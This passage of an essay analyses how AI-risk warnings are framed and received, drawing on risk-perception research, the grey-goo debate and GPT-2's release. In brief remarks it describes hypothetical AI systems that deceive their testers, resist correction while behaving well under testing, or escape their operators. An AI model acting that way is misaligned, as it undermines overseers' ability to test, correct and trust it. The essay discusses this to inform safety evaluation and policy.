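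Their count shows that the field is much wider than its reputation, but it overstates the gap somewhat. A search for "robust" returns a lot of work on noisy data. The review also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and captured only part of the work that wasn't peer reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that extinction talk makes people resist safety rules, but they didn't test this, and a count of papers can't show it. They call existential risk a significant area of research and are not trying to dismiss it, and Kasirzadeh signed the one-sentence statement in 2023.

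One proposal is to treat AI safety as another branch of technological safety, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. This would help if people came to think of "AI safety" the way they think of "aviation safety". Until then, it puts a wider range of work under a name that many listeners still associate with extinction, so someone who dismisses the risk of extinction can dismiss all of that work too.

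Lee Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, argued that a general term like "AI risk" calls up whatever example comes most easily to mind, and that for many listeners this is a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Films strengthen that association. A newspaper editor can illustrate a story about AI risk with a still from *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war. A slow fall in the hiring of junior accountants has no equally familiar image.

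The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described the opposite experience in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He complained that newcomers often assume the danger must be a person who deliberately uses AI to kill, because a machine that does it unprompted sounds like "weird sci-fi", and said he had to correct them repeatedly. Both accounts are impressions from people who often explain AI risk, and their audiences may have been different. But in both, listeners hear a vague warning and fill in a scenario the speaker didn't intend.

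### The motte-and-bailey charge

Some critics think the vagueness is useful to the people who warn. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described the general pattern, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the bold claim once the attacker has gone. He named it after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bold claim is like the bailey, a pleasant enclosed area that was hard to defend, and the modest claim is like the motte, a mound with a cramped but secure tower.

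In the AI case, the bold claim is that the technology may kill everyone, and the modest claim is that criminals will use it to do harm. Suppose a campaigner calls for a halt to AI development because it may cause human extinction. When a sceptic asks how, the campaigner talks about cyberattacks and home-made pathogens. The sceptic agrees that these dangers are real, and the campaigner then tells a reporter that even sceptics accept the case for a halt.

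Hendrycks's remarks in 2023 fit only part of this pattern. Naming bioweapons is a fair answer to how AI could cause extinction, because an engineered pandemic is one possible route. But "societal-scale risks" is a weaker phrase than "extinction", because an attack that killed a million people would be a societal-scale disaster without threatening the species. To support the charge, a critic would have to show that Hendrycks used agreement about the smaller disaster to support the larger claim, and neither the press release nor the list of pathways shows this.

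The charge of retreating from one claim to another is also harder to prove against a movement than against a person. One researcher may sincerely defend the claim about extinction and another the claim about misuse. Neither has retreated, but a minister who hears both claims under the name "AI safety" may think the same people keep changing their position.

Dismissing all the warnings together is the same mistake in reverse. The critic shows that the superintelligence scenario is weak, then claims to have refuted the more defensible warnings as well.

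### The reply that the risks share causes and remedies

Many people who warn about AI would say they present the risks together because the risks share a cause. The pause letter warned of an "out-of-control race" between labs, and such a race could plausibly make several kinds of harm more likely. A company in a hurry has less time to check whether its model gives bad medical advice, helps poisoners or evades oversight.

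*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, makes a similar point about remedies. Most work that might help prevent extinction also applies to smaller safety and ethics problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those problems, which are more concrete. ARCHES calls this overlap "a feature, not a bug", because it lets people with different worries work together. Campaigners have tried the same approach in policy. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three US policies meant to address both present and future harms.

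The reply is convincing for some measures. An outside audit could check a model both for dangerous knowledge and for signs that it deceives its testers, and a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent every kind of harm. The reply is much less convincing for other measures. Watermarks help people recognise fake videos but would not restrain a system that had escaped its operators, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop today's scams.

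Even when several dangers share a remedy, the evidence for each is separate, and the shared remedy makes it less necessary to bundle the claims. If misuse alone justifies audits, a campaigner can argue for them on that basis, and a minister who doubts every loss-of-control scenario still has a reason to require them. But this argument doesn't support measures that only loss of control could justify, such as a ban on superintelligence.

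### Calling loss of control an accident

Some people who worry about loss of control think a better name would help. Sharkey suggested using the term "AI accidents" whenever the harm is unintended. It would cover a self-driving car crash, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner, and a superintelligence with a badly designed goal. Sceptics and people who are worried could then agree that accidents matter and disagree only about how large they might get. Sharkey also hoped that officials who would be embarrassed to raise superintelligence in a meeting would find it already on the agenda, as the most extreme case of a familiar problem.

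*Proposal*, a 2023 forum post, makes the case with an imagined conversation. Alice hears that Bob is worried about existential risk from AI and assumes he means misuse. Bob tries to correct her by explaining "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can lead an AI to the same harmful steps, and she loses interest. In a second version, Bob says "accident risk", and Alice immediately thinks of factories and car crashes and asks about laboratory testing. The post puts the chance that Alice looks into the subject at about 10% in the first version and 30% in the second, but these figures are guesses.

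In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects that the word "accident" lets developers off too lightly. He expects any catastrophe to come from companies that knew the danger and cut corners under competitive pressure, as polluters do, and he thinks the word hides that pressure. Byrnes and Rohin Shah answered that an accident can still be somebody's fault. For example, Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame.

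Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He doubted that "recklessness", which someone else had suggested, would work either, because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about other people.

One early reader of Sharkey's proposal also objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that it will do harm by following its instructions too well. Another predicted a new motte and bailey, in which everyone agrees to "prevent accidents" and then finds they have signed up to a programme about superintelligence. Sharkey did hope to get superintelligence onto the agenda unannounced, which makes that prediction more plausible.

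The new name would also merge two dangers that need different tests. A car maker can crash-test a hundred cars to learn how the next one will hold up. An AI system that resists correction might behave well while it is being tested, so good test results would be weaker evidence of safety. A minister who thought of both dangers as accidents might accept the same safety certificate for each.

Krueger would rather people dropped the labels and spelled out what they mean. Byrnes had already done so in the same discussion by describing an AI that kills every human even though the people who turned it on didn't want that. This description is longer than "accident risk", but a sceptic who hears it knows which scenario to dispute.

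## What risk-communication research finds about hazards presented together

Psychologists have tested how people judge several hazards at once, mostly using car trouble, illnesses and medicines. In some experiments, people judged a danger more likely when researchers spelled out what it included. In others, people worried less when the list of hazards was longer. A campaigner choosing between the phrase "AI risk" and a list of dangers would want to know which result to expect.

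### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to assess hazards with little track record, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. Anyone who relies on the diagram has to trust that its designers left out nothing important.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe their 1978 test of whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. Students looked at a tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures had each cause. One group of 93 saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw only three of the named causes and the "all other problems" branch.

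| Cause | Full tree | Starting system, ignition and mischief missing | Battery, fuel and engine missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

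The bottom row is the full-tree group's share for "all other problems" plus its shares for the missing causes. In the middle column, for example, that group attributed 39% of failures to the missing causes, so "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose to 14%, and the students spread the rest over the causes they could still see.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems" and the students only 16%. However, the groups are too small to conclude much from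 the difference.

These figures are shares of 100 failures, so they can't show whether people thought failure itself was more or less common. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree judged the car less likely to fail. If people judge AI risks the same way, a report that describes fraud and faulty software in detail and puts everything else under "other risks" will make the total risk look too small.

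The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), also found that adding detail to the branches had only small effects, while splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important. A report could therefore make misuse look more important by giving cyberattacks and bioweapons separate headings.

A follow-up experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the error: people fail to think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they assume that a competent designer would have shown every important cause. The main explanation was that people didn't think of the missing causes. Uncertainty about the branches made the error worse, and the assumption about the designer had no effect. That uncertainty is probably greater for AI risks than for car trouble, since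 even specialists disagree about whether the fatal Uber crash belongs under accidents or competitive pressure.

People often think first of the most dramatic example of a hazard. Slovic and colleagues report that students and members of the League of Women Voters judged that accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide. This doesn't show that newspapers caused the misjudgements, because editors may print what readers already find interesting. The findings fit Lee Sharkey's suspicion that "AI risk" makes people think of a murderous superintelligence.

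### Why a detailed description seems more likely

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. They express this in a formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B. The support for a description, s, is the strength of the evidence a person brings to mind for it. The theory assumes that spelling out what a description includes usually increases its support. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" gets more support than "death from an accident", although both cover the same deaths.

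Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman who had felt pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that only one diagnosis could be right and that their answers should add up to 100%.

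"None of the above" on the short list covers exactly the same illnesses as the last four entries on the long list, so the two should have had the same probability. On average, the doctors gave it 50% on the short list and gave the four entries a total of 69% on the long one. To apply the formula, set the combined support for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy at 1:

- On the short list, "none of the above" must have had a support of 1, because 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%.
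- On the long list, the same illnesses must have had a support of about 2.2, because 2.2 / (2.2 + 1) = 69%.

Naming three illnesses more than doubled the support for this group of diagnoses, and the doctors' estimate of the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors learned nothing new about the patient from the names. Pain in that part of the abdomen is the textbook sign of appendicitis, so they almost certainly knew already that the patient might have it.

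Longer lists can also affect what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever, a headache and a history of lupus. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it listed sinusitis with four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

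But a more detailed description can also make people overestimate a risk. In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each judged one possible outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack. Their average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These outcomes cover every possibility, but the estimates add up to 164%. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When students judged only survival or death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%. So a pollster who asks separate groups about AI-enabled bioweapons, rogue AI and AI-driven war and adds up the answers will probably overstate how much risk people see.

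Slovic and colleagues point to a case from the 1970s in which talking about a hazard made it seem more likely. Geneticists warned that laboratories splicing DNA might release dangerous new organisms. The public at first praised them for acting responsibly, but the debate then moved to increasingly frightening scenarios. Many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and the geneticists soon regretted raising it.

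People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had participants choose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of drawing no red marble in seven tries is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, so the second bet wins 52% of the time, but most people preferred the first.

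A common explanation is that people start from the chance of success on a single draw, here 10%, and don't adjust it far enough. Someone who did this with three independent AI risks of 10%, 10% and 5% would probably underestimate the chance of at least one harm, which is about 23%.

Carlson and Yates (1989) found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, though it can't be. Their answers looked as though they had averaged the two likelihoods. The error didn't come from reading "or" as "one but not both".

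### Weak hazards next to strong ones

Averaging could explain why a longer list of hazards sometimes reassures people. Suppose someone scores a stroke at 9 out of 10 for seriousness and a dry mouth at 1. If they add the scores, a drug that can cause both gets 10, which is worse than the 9 for a drug that can cause only strokes. If they average the scores, the drug that can cause both gets 5, so the extra side effect makes it seem safer.

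In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested this on American drug advertising, which has to mention frequent side effects as well as severe ones. In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe. They also remembered more of the serious ones, 3.18 on average against 2.78, so the minor ones hadn't distracted them.

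Four more experiments compared people who saw all the side effects with people who saw only the serious ones. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average severity ratings, divided by how much individual ratings vary.

| Drug | Format | People compared | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, for depression | Audio advertisement | 804 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, for sleep problems | Print advertisement | 400 | 0.25 |
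| Abilify, for depression | One-page summary of benefits and harms | 399 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Advertisement with the harms placed between the benefits | 452 | 0.30 |
| A drug for sleep problems | Side effects in ordinary type | 400 | 0.33 |

These experiments and one more give a pooled d of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw only serious side effects rated the severity higher than the average person who saw the full list. The effect is small, but it appeared with every drug. It disappeared when the researchers printed the serious side effects in large red type and the minor ones in small black type.

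Rating the side effects on the longer list as milder may not be entirely a mistake. A drug that causes strokes and dry mouths does have milder side effects, on average, than a drug that causes only strokes, and "how severe are the side effects?" could be a question about the average. Participants in the Concerta experiment also judged how safe the drug would be to take, which partly answers this objection. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that longer lists make drugs more attractive. In the Cymbalta and Lunesta experiments, the longer list had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Sivanathan and Kakkar infer an indirect effect because people who thought the side effects were milder also liked the drug more.

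*Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making* (Mourali and Yang, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,152 participants, in which adding a low risk to a high one made people see less overall risk in a drug and made them more likely to take it. These answers are harder to excuse because the question was about overall risk. In one version, described in Mourali and Yang's slides, *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, some participants considered a drug with a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps, while others considered a drug with the same risk plus a 1% chance of blurred vision. If the two side effects are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 30% to 30.7%, so the second drug is slightly riskier.

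Their explanation is that people sort each number into a category such as "high" or "low" and then average the categories. The effect disappeared when one side effect was extremely likely, when the task made people use the exact probabilities, and when a chart made it obvious that the risks add up, such as a stacked bar that gets taller with each risk.

Khan and Kupor (2017), in *Risk (Mis)Perception*, found the same pattern but explained it differently. People in their experiments found a drug that might cause seizures less threatening when it might also cause congestion and fatigue. They also found travel insurance for serious injuries less attractive when it covered minor ailments too. Khan and Kupor argue that people expect big events to be rarer than small ones, so a seizure seems less likely when it is listed with congestion. In the averaging explanation, by contrast, the minor items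 lower people's judgement of the whole package.

Attempts to find dilution elsewhere have had mixed results. Earlier research had found that people made less extreme predictions of a student's grades when given an irrelevant detail, such as the student's cheerfulness. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) found no such effect in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, a preregistered study of 796 people, a much larger sample than in the earlier research. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, also doubt that people simply average. In their experiments, an irrelevant detail weakened a prediction only if it made the person seem less typical of the relevant group, and a detail that made the person seem more typical could strengthen it.

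The failed replication doesn't directly contradict the drug studies, because a student's cheerfulness is irrelevant to grades, whereas a dry mouth is a real side effect. Three separate teams found the pattern with side effects, which is fairly good evidence that it holds for medicines but weaker evidence that people average whenever they see a list.

### Why longer lists have opposite effects

The Stanford doctors all judged the same set of illnesses, and only the description varied. In the drug experiments, by contrast, one group learned of additional hazards that the other had little reason to suspect.

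The added items also differed in strength. Appendicitis was a serious candidate for the woman's illness, so naming it gave the doctors a good reason to raise their estimate, whereas a dry mouth is trivial next to a stroke. Weak examples can also lower probability estimates, where support theory would predict an increase. In one experiment, students thought death from a natural cause was less likely when the description named a few improbable causes.

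So naming specific hazards will probably raise people's estimate of the risk if the hazards are about equally strong, but may lower it if some are much weaker. By that reasoning, a warning about "AI risk" in general will be less persuasive than one that names cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control. Adding that chatbots write dull essays may make the specific warning less persuasive.

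Participants in these experiments judged things such as cars, illnesses, drugs, marbles and grades, not AI, so any conclusion about AI warnings is an extrapolation. Researchers have run survey experiments on news about AI and extinction, but they tested whether such news reduces concern about present harms, not how people judge several hazards presented together.

A "weak" hazard can be mild, like a dry mouth, or unlikely, like the 1% chance of blurred vision. The difference matters for AI warnings because extinction is the gravest item on most lists of AI risks and, for many listeners, also the least believable. Khan and Kupor's result suggests that extinction would seem even more remote in a letter that also mentions job losses. Mourali and Yang's result suggests that a minister who thinks misuse is likely and a rogue superintelligence very unlikely might see less danger in the two together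 than in misuse alone. That would be a psychological route to something like wholesale dismissal, but the findings may not carry over to AI, because a robot uprising sounds absurd to many people and a 1% chance of blurred vision doesn't.

The drug experiments also didn't refute any of the hazards, which is the step that matters most in wholesale dismissal. A direct test would give some people a combined warning about rogue superintelligence and AI-made pathogens, and give others two separate warnings. Half of each group would then read a good rebuttal of the superintelligence scenario, and everyone would say whether they support a rule on pathogen testing. If the rebuttal lowered support for the rule more among people who had read the combined warning, bundling would have caused the extra drop. If it lowered support equally in both groups, presenting the risks separately would not help.

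### Grey goo and nanoparticles

Governments faced a bundle of this kind in 2003, when nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was attracting a lot of public money. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler had imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. If they escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume living things until little but "grey goo" was left. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider audience in a magazine essay in 2000.

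Toxicologists were worried about the very small particles that manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreens. Little was known about what some of these particles do in the lungs or in rivers. This danger did not depend on self-copying machines, so proving that such assemblers are impossible would not have made the particles any safer.

At a US House Science Committee hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology in April 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed self-replicating machines and argued against giving up the technology. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, called for research into the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, and warned that nanotechnology could lose public support as genetically modified food had. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which Congress passed that year, provided for research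 on environmental concerns and also ordered a study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines.

Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued about assemblers in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley had earlier objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells needs water and can make only a limited range of materials. He accused Drexler of frightening children with a monster that would never exist, but in the same passage he accepted that "there are real risks" in the future. He rejected only the danger from assemblers, and he didn't use his argument to oppose research on toxicity.

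In June 2003, after press reports that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine it. Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), discussed self-replicating machines, or "grey goo", in an annex and found no evidence that they would be possible in the foreseeable future. The main text treated nanoparticles as a much more serious concern. It recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, that factories and laboratories handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that an independent scientific committee assess them before companies use them in consumer products.

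The report's treatment of grey goo therefore didn't weaken its recommendations on nanoparticles. The alarm about grey goo may have helped, since it was part of the publicity that preceded the government's request, but the timing alone doesn't prove that. Prince Charles also separated grey goo from other concerns about nanotechnology in a newspaper article shortly before the report came out. He wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and that self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction, but he still asked for caution about nanotechnology.

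Even so, the government was slow to act on nanoparticles. The two academies had asked for a research centre with its own budget to study the particles' effects. In its 2005 reply, the government agreed that more research was needed but chose to rely mainly on existing funding. Two years later, its own advisers on the Council for Science and Technology criticised how little toxicology research had followed. By then the dispute was about funding and had little to do with grey goo.

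## How a doubted prediction lowers trust in other warnings

A rebuttal can also weaken other warnings by making people trust the warner less. Suppose a campaigner predicts an AI disaster by a certain date, and the date passes without one. A minister may then doubt the campaigner's other warnings, even about dangers that don't depend on the same assumptions. Some of this doubt is reasonable, because a person's record is evidence about their judgement. But the minister can doubt the campaigner without concluding that the other dangers aren't real.

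### A worked example

These numbers are again invented. The minister thinks there is a 60% chance that the campaigner is a reliable source. Forecasts from reliable sources fail 20% of the time, and those from unreliable sources fail 60% of the time. The campaigner's forecast fails.

- The chance of a reliable campaigner and a failed forecast was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
- The chance of an unreliable campaigner and a failed forecast was 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
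- The total chance of a failed forecast was 0.36, and 0.12 is a third of that, so the minister should now put the chance that the campaigner is reliable at one in three.

The campaigner then warns of a separate hazard, that a new AI model could help people make pathogens. The minister had put the probability of this hazard at 20%. A reliable source would give the warning 90% of the time if the hazard is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. An unreliable source would give it half the time whether or not the hazard is real.

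With the campaigner's old reputation, the chance of hearing the warning is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74 if the hazard is real, and (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.26 if it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the minister's new belief in the hazard:

(0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 42%

With the new reputation, the two chances are 0.63 and 0.37, so the warning raises the minister's estimate to 30%, an increase of 10 percentage points instead of 22.

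Even if the minister were certain that the campaigner was unreliable, the estimate of pathogen risk would only return to 20%, where it stood before the campaigner spoke. It would fall further only if the campaigner were more likely to warn of imaginary dangers than of real ones. A minister who says "they were wrong about superintelligence, so there is no pathogen risk" is treating worthless warnings as if they were reliably false.

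A government laboratory with no connection to the campaigner might then test the model and find that it does help. If that result is four times more likely when the hazard is real than when it is not, it multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by four, whatever the campaigner's reputation.

| Chance that the campaigner is reliable | Belief in the hazard after the warning | Belief after the warning and the laboratory's result |
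|---|---|---|
| 60%, before the failed forecast | 42% | 74% |
| 33%, after it | 30% | 63% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% |

An incident can also persuade people who don't trust campaigners. For example, OpenAI acknowledged the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and two states have taken it up.

The example treats reliability as a single trait, which is often too simple. Someone who is bad at predicting dates may be good at testing models for dangerous knowledge. If the failed forecast is not evidence about the skill the new warning depends on, the minister's belief should stay at 42%.

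### How people respond after false alarms

Psychologists call this loss of trust the false alarm effect, or the "cry wolf" effect. The book *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) examined how it varies with the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and whether explaining a false alarm restores credibility. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, says that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that repeated false alarms do more damage.

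Tornadoes provide much of the field evidence, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. False alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

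Because casualty figures can't show whether people ignored warnings, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area about what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, but they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Almost 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although the official rate in most areas was above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the official rate didn't predict the perceived one. It is therefore hard to say that people failed to act because they had noticed the false alarms and lost trust in the forecasters, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

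In a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to county records. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take it. However, the average rate in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. An effect would be hard to detect when nearly all participants had the same experience.

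People who issue warnings can also lose trust by staying silent. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes were both associated with less trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. A researcher who avoids mentioning an uncertain AI hazard for fear of looking alarmist risks the same kind of error as a forecaster who misses a tornado.

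### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the false-alarm rate in an experiment. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised them to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group. Half the groups also saw the probability of freezing.

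LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, on which the paper is based, reports results for 354 students over 60 simulated nights. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1 means they made the same choices as people who got no advice, and a higher score means they followed the advice more.

| Computer advises salt at | False-alarm rate | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability |
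|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

People who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions. At the 20% threshold, also showing people the probability improved both compliance and decisions. At the 40% threshold, people followed the advice less, perhaps because the computer gave no warning of many freezing nights. The false-alarm rates were all between 53% and 68%, so the experiment can't show what happens when false alarms are rare.

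In an earlier version of the task, participants who first received a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved. According to field studies of hurricanes, however, most people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again next time.

The experiment also shows why good advice can have a high false-alarm rate. Salting cost a fifth as much as an icy road, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer that followed this policy gave 45 warnings, and 29 of them were false alarms.

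A campaigner who recommends precautions therefore loses less trust when one proves unnecessary. Suppose a reliable source's precautions prove unnecessary 64% of the time and an unreliable source's 80%. One unnecessary precaution then lowers the probability that the campaigner is reliable from 60% to 55%, and belief in the separate hazard from 42% to 39%, compared with the drop to 30% in the first example.

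### From one hazard to another

These studies all concern repeated warnings about the same hazard, so none measured whether a false tornado alarm makes people less willing to evacuate before a flood. Ripberger and colleagues come closest, because the National Weather Service also issues flood warnings, and someone who distrusts the agency might ignore those too. A researcher could test this by checking whether people in counties with many false tornado alarms respond less to flood warnings from the same office.

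If a campaigner was wrong about superintelligence, a minister has some reason to trust the same campaigner less about pathogens. To dismiss all AI risks, the minister would also have to distrust people who never made the failed prediction, such as researchers at a biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory should lose credibility only if it relied on the campaigner's methods or information. A shared label such as "AI safety" is not enough reason to distrust it, though a busy official may not know who said what.

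AI warnings also differ from weather warnings in how quickly people learn the result. A tornado warning expires within hours, and a town that hears dozens of them can learn roughly how often they come true. People may not learn for decades whether a warning about advanced AI was right, so their impressions of the warner are likely to matter more than any record of accuracy.

### Alarmism and the release of GPT-2

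In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that if too many concerns raised in the name of existential safety turn out to be unreasonable, people might see the whole discussion as inflammatory and counterproductive. They considered this a danger in its own right, because a society that can't discuss a risk sensibly is less likely to prevent it. They were also careful not to overstate the present danger, and wrote that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk.

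They listed alarmism beside other obstacles, including political polarisation and the association with science fiction. In discussing polarisation, they cited an argument that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They worried that false alarms would damage discussion of existential risk. They did not claim that the damage would reach work on fraud or faulty software, and they based the "cry wolf" effect on Breznitz's book rather than on evidence about AI.

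Critics often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as an example of crying wolf. In February 2019 the company announced the language model, which wrote more fluently than earlier systems, but released only a much smaller version. People usually remember OpenAI as having called the model too dangerous to release, a phrase that appeared in headlines. The company's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, was more tentative. OpenAI said it was concerned about malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and said it wasn't sure it was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

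The critics are right that withholding GPT-2 prevented no known disaster. But OpenAI was taking a precaution under uncertainty, so the episode should lower trust in its other warnings less than a failed prediction would. OpenAI was also right about the type of harm, since criminals now use much more capable models for scams, though it was wrong, or at least early, to worry about GPT-2.

OpenAI was concerned about misuse of GPT-2 and did not predict in its announcement that the model would escape control or kill anyone. A critic who cites the announcement against extinction warnings is therefore using doubts about one kind of scenario to dismiss another. Any loss of trust should also apply only to people who were involved. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked on GPT-2, so the episode should lower trust in his warnings, but not in those of Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell.

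### Forecasts that have not come due

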